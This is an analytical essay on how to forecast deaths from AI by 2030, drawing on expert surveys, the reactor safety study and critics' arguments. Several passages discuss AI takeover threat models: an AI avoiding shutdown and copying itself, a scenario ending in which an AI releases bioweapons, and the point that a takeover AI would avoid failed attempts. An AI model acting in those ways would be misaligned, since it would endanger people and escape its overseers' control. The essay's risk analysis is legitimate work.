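The power laws that fit past wars and epidemics offer a rough way to convert a forecast for a million deaths into one for a tenth of humanity, or 830 million. With an exponent of k, raising the threshold by a factor of 830 divides the probability by 830<sup>k</sup>. If the chance of a million deaths really were 21%, as the press assumed, the chance of 830 million would be roughly 21% divided by 830<sup>k</sup>.

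| Exponent k | At least 1 million | At least 830 million (10%) | At least 4.15 billion (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (close to Clauset's for wars) | 21% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.71 (Marani and colleagues' for epidemics) | 21% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 21% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Even under that misreading, the Delphi figure would imply a chance of well under 1% that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. With an exponent of 0.5, that chance is between LEAP's 0.3% estimate and its 1% estimate for rapid progress. The same conversion reduces Samotsvety's 10% to about 0.35% over ten years with an exponent of 0.5, and to about 0.01% with an exponent of 1.

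The conversion also works in reverse. With an exponent of 0.5, LEAP's 0.3% probability of a tenth of humanity dying becomes an 8.6% probability of a million deaths, which is high but possible. An exponent of 1 gives 249%, which is impossible. Anyone who accepts the 0.3% must therefore reject a curve that steep or believe that the largest disasters have a different cause from the smaller ones.

An AI takeover could be such a cause. Suppose a forecaster puts a 21% chance on at least a million deaths by 2030, including a 1% chance of a takeover that kills nearly everyone. Her probability of at least 830 million deaths must then be at least 1%, even if the curve for wars and epidemics implies a lower one.

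### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with these outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

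On AI the two groups did differ. This is the probability each had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
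| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

There is only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimates of AI deaths are too low as well. Four related results are a small sample, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and the size of the risk they saw by 2100. Forecasters were also too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate all technology.

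A forecast of AI deaths depends on the forecaster's views about how fast AI will improve and what powerful AI will do. The resolved questions test views about the speed of progress, but hardly anything has yet tested views about what powerful AI will do. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress should raise her estimate of AI deaths only if she thinks faster progress makes them more likely, as LEAP's experts do.

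### Which scenario late 2026 resembles

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included a question about which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. On average, experts gave 23% to rapid progress, 49% to moderate progress and 28% to slow progress. Murphy and colleagues report these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, could have answered the same way.

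Each scenario has detailed criteria. A capability counts only if an AI system can do the work about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Rarely produces new solutions to hard problems | Helps teams make rapid but incremental advances | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months |
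| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Such cars exist | Such cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Housework | Robots make coffee in some modern homes | Robots do so in any American home | Robots work in any home and can fix the plumbing |

In mathematics, AI has already passed the slow scenario. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. According to Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one had been solved at the time. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

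Software has moved nearly as fast. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that the best model at the end of the year would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. A model that completes 80% of three-hour tasks can probably complete about half of tasks several times as long, so the preview was near the slow scenario's level for 2030 four and a half years early.

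Physical work has changed much less. Waymo, the main American driverless taxi service, still runs only in certain places. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure. Driving therefore still fits the slow scenario.

The moderate scenario best matches AI overall in late 2026, although mathematics is close to the rapid scenario and driving is still in the slow one. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, and AI has four more years to improve, so the 28% for slow progress now looks much too high and the 23% for rapid progress too low.

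A reader can work out roughly how much this should change LEAP's forecast for 2030. With the 2025 weights, and a risk of about 0.1% in the moderate scenario, the three scenarios average to the panel's unconditional 0.3%:

28% × 0.08% + 49% × 0.1% + 23% × 1% = 0.3%

The 0.1% is the value needed to make the sum work, not the panel's own figure. If a reader gives 5% to slow progress, 45% to moderate and 50% to rapid, the overall estimate rises to about 0.55%. Giving 100% to rapid progress would raise it to 1%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the whole decade and for extinction alone, so most of the gap between his estimate and the median LEAP expert's must come from what they expect powerful AI to do once it exists.

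### Who answers and how researchers ask

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Four years later, after much faster progress than most had expected, LEAP's experts gave 5%. The most likely explanation for the lower estimate is that the two groups contained different kinds of expert. LEAP chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and about 35% of its experts work on policy and 10% are economists.

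Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, partly through an open form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. They warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than others in their field. The experts also rated only the risks they knew best, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people, many of whom had chosen to work on that danger. An epidemiologist is well qualified to judge the risk of epidemics, for example, but she may have entered the field because she already found them unusually alarming.

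The results also depend on how researchers combine the answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%. LEAP's catastrophe figures are medians and the Delphi figures are averages, so a few very worried people could raise the Delphi figures far more. The range that Saeri and colleagues give around their 21.5% estimate, from 16.9% to 26.4%, allows for chance in which experts took part, but not for the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

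The wording of a question affects estimates most when the probabilities are tiny. The tournament's organisers tested this in a separate survey of the public. When people answered with a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When other people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. Many people treat 1% as the smallest percentage they can give, so a person who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 5%.

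The effect is probably much weaker on experts, who are more used to small numbers. But a forecaster who thinks in whole percentages cannot express LEAP's 0.08%. Rounding it up to 1% makes the risk about twelve times larger, and in a table of results the rounding looks like a real difference of opinion.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who advises LEAP, thinks the panel is extremely valuable but distrusts its most extreme questions. He co-wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people encounter, don't come from a validated model or method. This objection is somewhat weaker for forecasts of a million deaths from AI, because wars and epidemics have killed that many people.

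### Why debate didn't close the gap

Few superforecasters or AI experts changed their minds during the tournament, although they had months to argue and a financial reason to persuade one another. This suggests that hearing different arguments was not the only reason they disagreed.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a concerned group of AI experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during about eight weeks of work.

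The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a leading model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap. This suggests that the next few years of evidence may not settle the argument, although a single dramatic event could still do more to settle it than the answer to any question the participants thought of.

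The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, as the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and change the world more slowly.

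## What a sound forecast of deaths in the next few years must contain

Long before AI researchers, nuclear engineers had to forecast a disaster that nobody had seen. Their forecast is a useful model because expert critics examined it in public and a real accident soon followed.

### The reactor study and its critics

By the early 1970s about fifty commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had melted down. Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a meltdown had gone badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes experts in the 1950s who refused to give any number. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> a year, a range that was implausibly low and too wide to be useful.

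The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years. The team calculated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts instead of guessing it directly. They drew event trees, which start from one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follow the ways the safety systems might then work or fail. They also drew fault trees, which trace a failed system back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause the failure. They estimated the chance at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the true figure might lie between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

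The Commission then asked seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, approved of the method. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated", though they could not say by how much. Lewis agreed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, later suggested an error factor of 20 in either direction for the probabilities of accidents that kill people quickly, which would make the highest plausible value 400 times the lowest, instead of 25 times.

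The reviewers criticised the team's use of a geometric mean, which also appears in estimates of AI risk. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred made the other two rods fail, all three would fail once in a million times. The team took the geometric mean of these two answers, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", since an ordinary average gives a figure hundreds of times higher. The essay that reduced a group's estimate of AI risk from 18.7% to 1.6% also used a geometric mean.

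The team also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. A forecaster makes a similar mistake if she applies the results of a laboratory trial of 2025 models to the models of late 2026 and keeps the same range.

The reviewers accepted the use of expert judgment. They compared it to the odds at a racetrack, where people who have watched many races predict the results remarkably well. They worried only about steps nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. By that standard, a virologist can reasonably estimate how often a novice will ruin a cell culture, but nobody has similar experience of how a superintelligence would treat people after a takeover.

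In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread a small loss of cooling water. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. Bartel reports that Budnitz, who sat on the review, said decades later that the team had missed no important sequence of events and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

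The evidence supports him more on the sequences than on the frequencies. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the total was 500, a rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years gives only a 2.5% chance of a meltdown. A rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's own range, gives 12%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 39%. A single accident cannot settle which rate is right, but this one fits the wider range better. The study was most useful for showing where accidents would start, which an overall percentage could not show.

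### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, devised a test for choosing whose judgment to use when a forecast depends on judgment. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that each expert answers the real questions along with about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

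Over ten test questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's ranges about once. A good expert would miss three or more times by chance in 7% of cases, and five or more times in only 0.2%. The analysts use these probabilities to give each expert an accuracy score, then multiply it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Accuracy scores vary far more than scores for narrowness, so an expert cannot make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

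Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 such studies, on subjects that include volcanoes, terrorism and the doses at which biological weapons harm people. Only about a quarter of the experts (133 of 516) gave ranges that passed the usual 5% statistical test. When the analysts used some of the test questions to weight the experts by performance and the rest to check the result, this did better than weighting the experts equally in 42 of the 49 studies.

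Cooke was testing his own method, and its gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weighting was slightly more accurate, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Forecasters of rare disasters usually err by making their ranges too narrow, so they have good reason to report the equally weighted result as well.

The method suits some AI questions better than others. Colson and Cooke consider it ideal for estimating the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which researchers could measure in principle and for which they have related animal data. At the other extreme they put the behaviour of a god, about which nobody has measurements. The spread of an engineered virus is closer to the toxicity example, and the behaviour of a superintelligence is closer to that of a god.

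Parry and colleagues came close to running this kind of test when they asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial of AI help. The superforecasters were more accurate, which is a reason to give them more weight on similar questions, but one trial is much weaker evidence than ten test questions.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews ten ways to estimate the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Beard, Rowe and Fox doubt that Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, can work for such events. Someone who predicts next year's AI results well may be no better at predicting a catastrophe, and they see no obvious way to find out. They rate no method best overall, but they rate one person's unsupported opinion very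 low for its handling of uncertainty. Every estimate of AI risk in their review rested at least partly on opinion. They also note that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who published estimates reported having had such training.

A long record can expose a forecaster who is wrong about ordinary events, but it cannot show whether her 1% for an AI catastrophe should have been 0.01%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay that Narayanan co-wrote, imagines two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%. The essay calculates that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

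### Nine requirements

Together with the problems in the AI forecasts themselves, this experience suggests nine things that a forecast of deaths from AI needs.

1. An event that people can later agree has or hasn't happened. "More than 10% of the people alive on 1 January 2027 are dead by the end of 2030, but not everyone" is such an event, and "catastrophe" is not. The wording must also make clear whether extinction counts.

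2. A short window. Beard and colleagues note that the success of even the best forecasters falls off markedly for events more than twelve months ahead. The reactor team also refused to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because those reactors would differ from the ones it had studied. AI changes much faster than reactors did, so separate figures for 2027, 2028 and 2029 are more useful than one for the century.

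3. An attribution rule. A workable one names a judge. For example, a death might count if an official inquiry concludes that it would probably not have happened without the AI system. The rule should also cover cases in which no inquiry reports, as had happened with the Minab school strike by late November.

4. A base rate, or a reason for rejecting one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts AI with asteroids, for which astronomers can combine thousands of small impacts with a physical model to estimate the frequency of large ones. A forecaster who has neither a record nor a model should admit it, because her number is then a personal judgment.

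5. A causal chain with evidence for each link. The chain lets a critic replace one weak estimate without discarding the rest. It does not guarantee agreement. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic, which used the same simple model and differed more than ten-million-fold. But because both sides showed their steps, a reader can find the one they disagree about.

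6. The assumed pace of AI progress. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was about twelve times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A figure that leaves out the pace combines a view about technology with a view about danger, and new evidence about one of them cannot then correct it.

7. A range as well as a central figure. Lewis and colleagues preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number when data were thin. They also found that some readers had mistaken the reactor study's medians for averages, which are higher, so a forecaster should say which she is giving. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, adds something that a range cannot express. According to Beard and colleagues, its authors use one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how confident they are, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Samotsvety,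 for example, could have stated more confidence in its 22% for a natural pandemic, which started from a historical count, than in its 10% for AI.

8. The forecaster's record, preferably on test questions from the same field. It matters most for the ordinary links in the chain, such as how soon AI will pass a given test.

9. Early signs that would raise or lower the figure, and by how much. Disasters are rare, but near misses are more common. Astronomers who have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth can still learn from those that pass close by. For AI, useful signs include a false missile warning that officers catch in time, or an outbreak that starts with a chatbot's help and soon ends.

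The last requirement also tests whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. Suppose she puts the risk at 1%, thinks a particular warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2028, and would raise her estimate to 3% if it did. If it doesn't appear, she must lower her estimate to 0.5%, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. A forecaster who raises her estimate after every bad sign but never lowers it in quiet years is being inconsistent.

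### Four claims against the requirements

The table applies the requirements to four of the best-known figures. It covers only the material that accompanied each figure, which for Hubinger's was a short public reply to Coxon.

| Requirement | Hubinger: above 10% | MIT Delphi: 21.5% | LEAP: 0.3% | Greenblatt: 50%, given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event people can judge | Yes, everyone dies | No, any of ten kinds of harm | Yes, more than 10% die within five years | Partly, an average toll |
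| Short window | Ten years | Five years | To 2030 | None |
| Attribution rule | None, but it hardly matters | Categories that overlap | Directly caused by AI | Caused by the takeover |
| Base rate or reason against | None | None | None shared by the panel | Human coups, for one part |
| Causal chain | A cause without steps | None | None | Yes, with little evidence |
| Pace of AI progress | Superintelligence, with no date | Not stated | Slow and rapid scenarios | Takeover assumed |
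| Range | A minimum only | 16.9% to 26.4%, too narrow | 0.08% to 1%, by scenario | None |
| Record | Untested | Untested | Some short-range AI forecasts | Untested |
| Early signs | Implied: AI doing AI research | None | Criteria for each scenario | None |

Hubinger's figure, more than the others, needs to be split into the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade and the chance that it then kills everyone. Ten per cent could mean that these chances are 80% and 12.5% respectively, or 20% and 50%. If superintelligence arrived next year, a forecaster with the first view should raise her estimate only to 12.5%, while one with the second should raise hers to 50%. Someone who knows only the total cannot tell how alarmed to be by rapid AI progress.

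The MIT study used a better procedure than most AI surveys. Beard and colleagues rated Delphi and similar methods among the strongest available and wanted researchers to use them more for AI. But asking about the chance of a million deaths would have done more to produce a forecast of deaths than another round of answers.

LEAP comes closest to a sound forecast. It mainly lacks a separate figure for extinction and the reasons behind the median. The institute could ask the panel about each step, but each expert would have to multiply her own probabilities before the institute took the median, because multiplying the medians can give a different answer. For example, three experts might put the first of two steps at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the second at 90%, 50% and 10%. Both medians are 50%, which suggests a 25% chance that both steps happen. But the experts' own probabilities for the two together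 are 9%, 25% and 9%, so their median is 9%.

Greenblatt gives the steps that the others leave out, but he doesn't give a time window. The most useful part of his estimate for a forecast to 2030 is the share of people who would die while AIs were seizing power.

### What a forecast means for one person

A forecast about humanity implies a risk for the average person. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. The average person's chance of dying this way by then is at least 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

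| Average toll if it happens | Average person's risk by the end of 2030 | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% of humanity | 0.5% | 1 in 800 |
| Everyone | 1% | 1 in 400 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published similar figures so that readers could compare reactors with everyday dangers. In 1969 an American's chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 in a road accident and 1 in 1,600 in an accident of any kind. So even the lowest row is as large as the road risk, and the middle row is twice the risk from all accidents.

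Such comparisons can mislead. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the agency that began the reactor study, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. According to Bartel, critics objected that anyone can calculate the odds of a poker hand exactly, while the accident estimate was very uncertain. Likewise, the road figure comes from a count of 55,791 deaths, but the 1% is an assumption. Road deaths also happen steadily, whereas this forecast implies a 1% chance that at least 830 million people die and a 99% chance of no such catastrophe. People would face different risks, too. For example, a New Zealander would be much more likely than a Canadian to survive a famine after a nuclear war.

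Some people accept far higher estimates of their own risk. In an online forum exchange in 2026, a donor accepted a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within two years, which is about 1 in 20 a year, or 200 times the figure in the lowest row of the table. The other person pointed out that AI would then make up about 95% of the donor's risk of dying in that time, which implies a risk of about 0.5% from everything else. The donor agreed and thought the share was probably higher.

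If the donor's risk is typical, the expected share of humanity killed by AI by mid-2028 is 10%. That requires at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, even if it would kill everyone, and a 20% chance if it would kill half. The donor put the risk at 20% by mid-2030. Under LEAP's median forecast for 2030, an average person's risk of dying in a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is at most 0.3%, even if every such catastrophe kills everyone.

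Unlike most claims, the donor's figure covers a short window and a clear event. The donor attributed much of the early risk to biological attacks, and also cited drones, toxins and a collapse of the food supply. But the donor gave no base rate or chain of steps to support a figure of that size. If AI-assisted biological attacks are that likely to kill hundreds of millions of people by mid-2028, smaller or failed attacks should probably appear first. If 2027 passes without any, the donor should lower the estimate well before the two years are up.

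## How critics and proponents decide how much evidence is enough

The burden of belief is the evidence needed to accept a claim as probable. The burden of action is the evidence needed to justify a precaution, and it is often smaller. For example, a homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely still buys insurance. Similarly, a reader can reject the donor's 10% and still want her government to stockpile vaccines.

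Some critics reject numerical forecasts of AI risk but still take the risk seriously. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP in the Prothom Alo report that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", but that governments should still regulate AI. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable, but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears altogether.

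### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case against these probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence when someone forecasts extinction from AI.

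A forecaster could support a probability with a base rate from similar past events, a reliable model or her own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no similar past events and no reliable model. They also argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough, since a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecast about aliens.

Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people may be likelier to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range. This part of the critics' case is weaker, because forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and nobody knows which error is larger.

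Much of the criticism is weaker for smaller death tolls, where forecasters can use past pandemics, crop models and laboratory trials. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept using expected losses to set priorities for biological risks but reject it for extinction by AI. They even think Amodei's suggestion that swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet deserves study.

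However, their original essay says that estimates are also unfounded for catastrophes that would kill billions of people without ending humanity. Their objection therefore applies almost fully to a claim that a takeover would kill half of humanity, but only partly to a claim that AI could help somebody start a pandemic that kills a million. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who fear extinction know little about the fields the deaths would come from. This gap in knowledge is easier to fill for a pandemic, because forecasters can ask virologists.

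A reader correctly replied beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but that forecast has no better method behind it than the ones they criticise. Refusing to give a number is not neutral either, because a government that does nothing on the grounds that no estimate is sound is still relying on an estimate that the risk is too low to justify action. This doesn't mean that the risk is high.

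### Claims that an observation could refute

Khlaaf told Scripps News that scientific claims require falsifiability, "to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A claim is falsifiable if someone can describe an observation that would show it to be wrong. The claims in this debate differ a good deal in how well they meet that requirement.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
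|---|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036 | Anyone alive in 2037 | Nothing that a person could observe |
| If anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies | People surviving alongside such an AI | Nothing that a person could observe |
| There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 | No single outcome | No single outcome |
| AI will kill at least a million people by the end of 2030, but not everyone | No such event by then | Such an event, under an agreed attribution rule |

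A claim that AI will kill many people but leave survivors is easier to test than a claim of extinction, because people would be alive to check it whether or not it came true. Adding a probability makes either claim harder to test. For example, a forecast of a 10% chance of a million deaths is not disproved whether or not the deaths happen.

Soares regards the details of how AI would kill people as beside the point. He told Scripps News that he worries about an AI that can start from almost nothing and invent its own weapons, by methods people cannot imagine. Russell made a similar argument to AFP, saying that if chimpanzees were asked how humans could wipe them out, they probably couldn't give all the right answers. Xing called this kind of argument "handwaving". He thinks it is fine in a debate, but he thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

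Soares has a point that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. A beginner can predict that she will lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But she knows this because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. His reply also doesn't support the claim that terrorists with a chatbot could kill a tenth of humanity. People understand outbreaks well enough to describe the steps, so Xing's demand is reasonable for that claim.

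On the other side, Xing said that designs for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, but attacks are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work. This is good evidence that information alone does not produce mass death. It applies less well to a virus, because a chemical attacker needs more material for every extra victim, while an infection spreads without further supplies.

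Proponents can also make their argument easier to test by focusing on its early steps. On 5 November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The report came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A proponent who expects AI to improve itself into superintelligence should be able to say what pace in 2027 would count against that prediction.

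### Pinker on safety and doom

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepts some of the dangers and rejects others. His *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) replies to a blogger who puts the chance of extinction by AI at about 20% and had challenged him to a public debate. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, and thinks doomsday scenarios do nothing to help.

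Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Pinker's main argument in the September letter is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He also thinks that people who imagine an AI sacrificing humanity to make paperclips confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

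Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level, such as just below human ability. In 2022 he and Pinker argued about models that could not add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such failures, but they did. Alexander reports that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question about how fluids move. Pinker admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家.

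Alexander's argument about ability is stronger than Pinker's. But a more capable AI need not want power, so his reply on that point doesn't show that a takeover is likely. Pinker is also right that the need for experiments constrains anyone who designs a new pathogen, human or AI, because somebody has to grow it and find out what it does. This is as much of an obstacle to killing a tenth of humanity as to killing everyone, but much less of one for an attacker who copies a known virus.

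The argument about dominance applies only to takeovers. A terrorist using AI already wants to kill people, so it doesn't matter whether the AI does. That explains how Pinker can dismiss extinction and still worry about bioterrorism. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, takes a similar position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 but says many of the risks are real.

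Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects extinction as the standard for judging AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. It also calls many scenarios for smaller catastrophes speculative at best. Both points are right, since a claim doesn't become well supported just because it is less extreme than extinction.

### Waiting for a million deaths

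Some critics will accept only evidence of what has already happened. The essayist Freddie deBoer writes that he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when somebody can show them to him now. Taken literally, his rule would also exclude the prediction that AI will be harmless. He breaks the rule in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* by offering a bet on the next three years.

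A more common standard is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) applies it to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The amount of evidence needed depends on the starting probability. To move someone from 1 in 10 million to 1%, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Someone who started at 1 in 6, the highest of Freitas-Groff's priors, would already be far above 1%.

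One commenter on an online forum starts with a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction within ten years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. The commenter lowers this a hundredfold because humans live all over the globe and have little to fear from other species. The commenter would raise the estimate a great deal if an AI catastrophe killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model that used real data still gave a high risk.

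Few people in this debate say as clearly as this commenter what would change their minds. But a low default estimate is also a forecast, and this one assumes that AI adds almost nothing to the extinction risk measured in species that never built it. As in the particle accelerator example, the chance that the argument is flawed adds more to the total risk than the calculated figure does. If there is a 1% chance that mammals are the wrong comparison, and a 1% risk of extinction if they are, that adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the commenter's estimate.

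Proponents object that people who wait for such proof may act too late to prevent the deaths. Soares told Scripps News that once robots can build factories and more robots, people may silently pass a point of no return. "You have to stop before then," he said. Christiano, speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government, though Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

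How dangerous it is to wait for a disaster as evidence depends on the cause. If AI disasters followed the same pattern as past wars and epidemics, only 1% to 3% of those that killed a million people would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, so the first million-death disaster would almost certainly serve as a warning. A takeover might give no such warning, since a capable AI would avoid failed attempts. The commenter's test, which requires AI to have already killed a million people, is therefore reasonable for the largest pandemics and wars but poor for the takeover scenarios that worry Soares. It makes no sense for the claim that AI could kill a million people, because that claim could then be accepted only after the deaths had happened.

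Governments may act sooner than that. Russell told AFP that it might take "a massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make them act. United Nations agencies have estimated that the Chernobyl accident will eventually kill up to 4,000 people, or 0.4% of the commenter's million.

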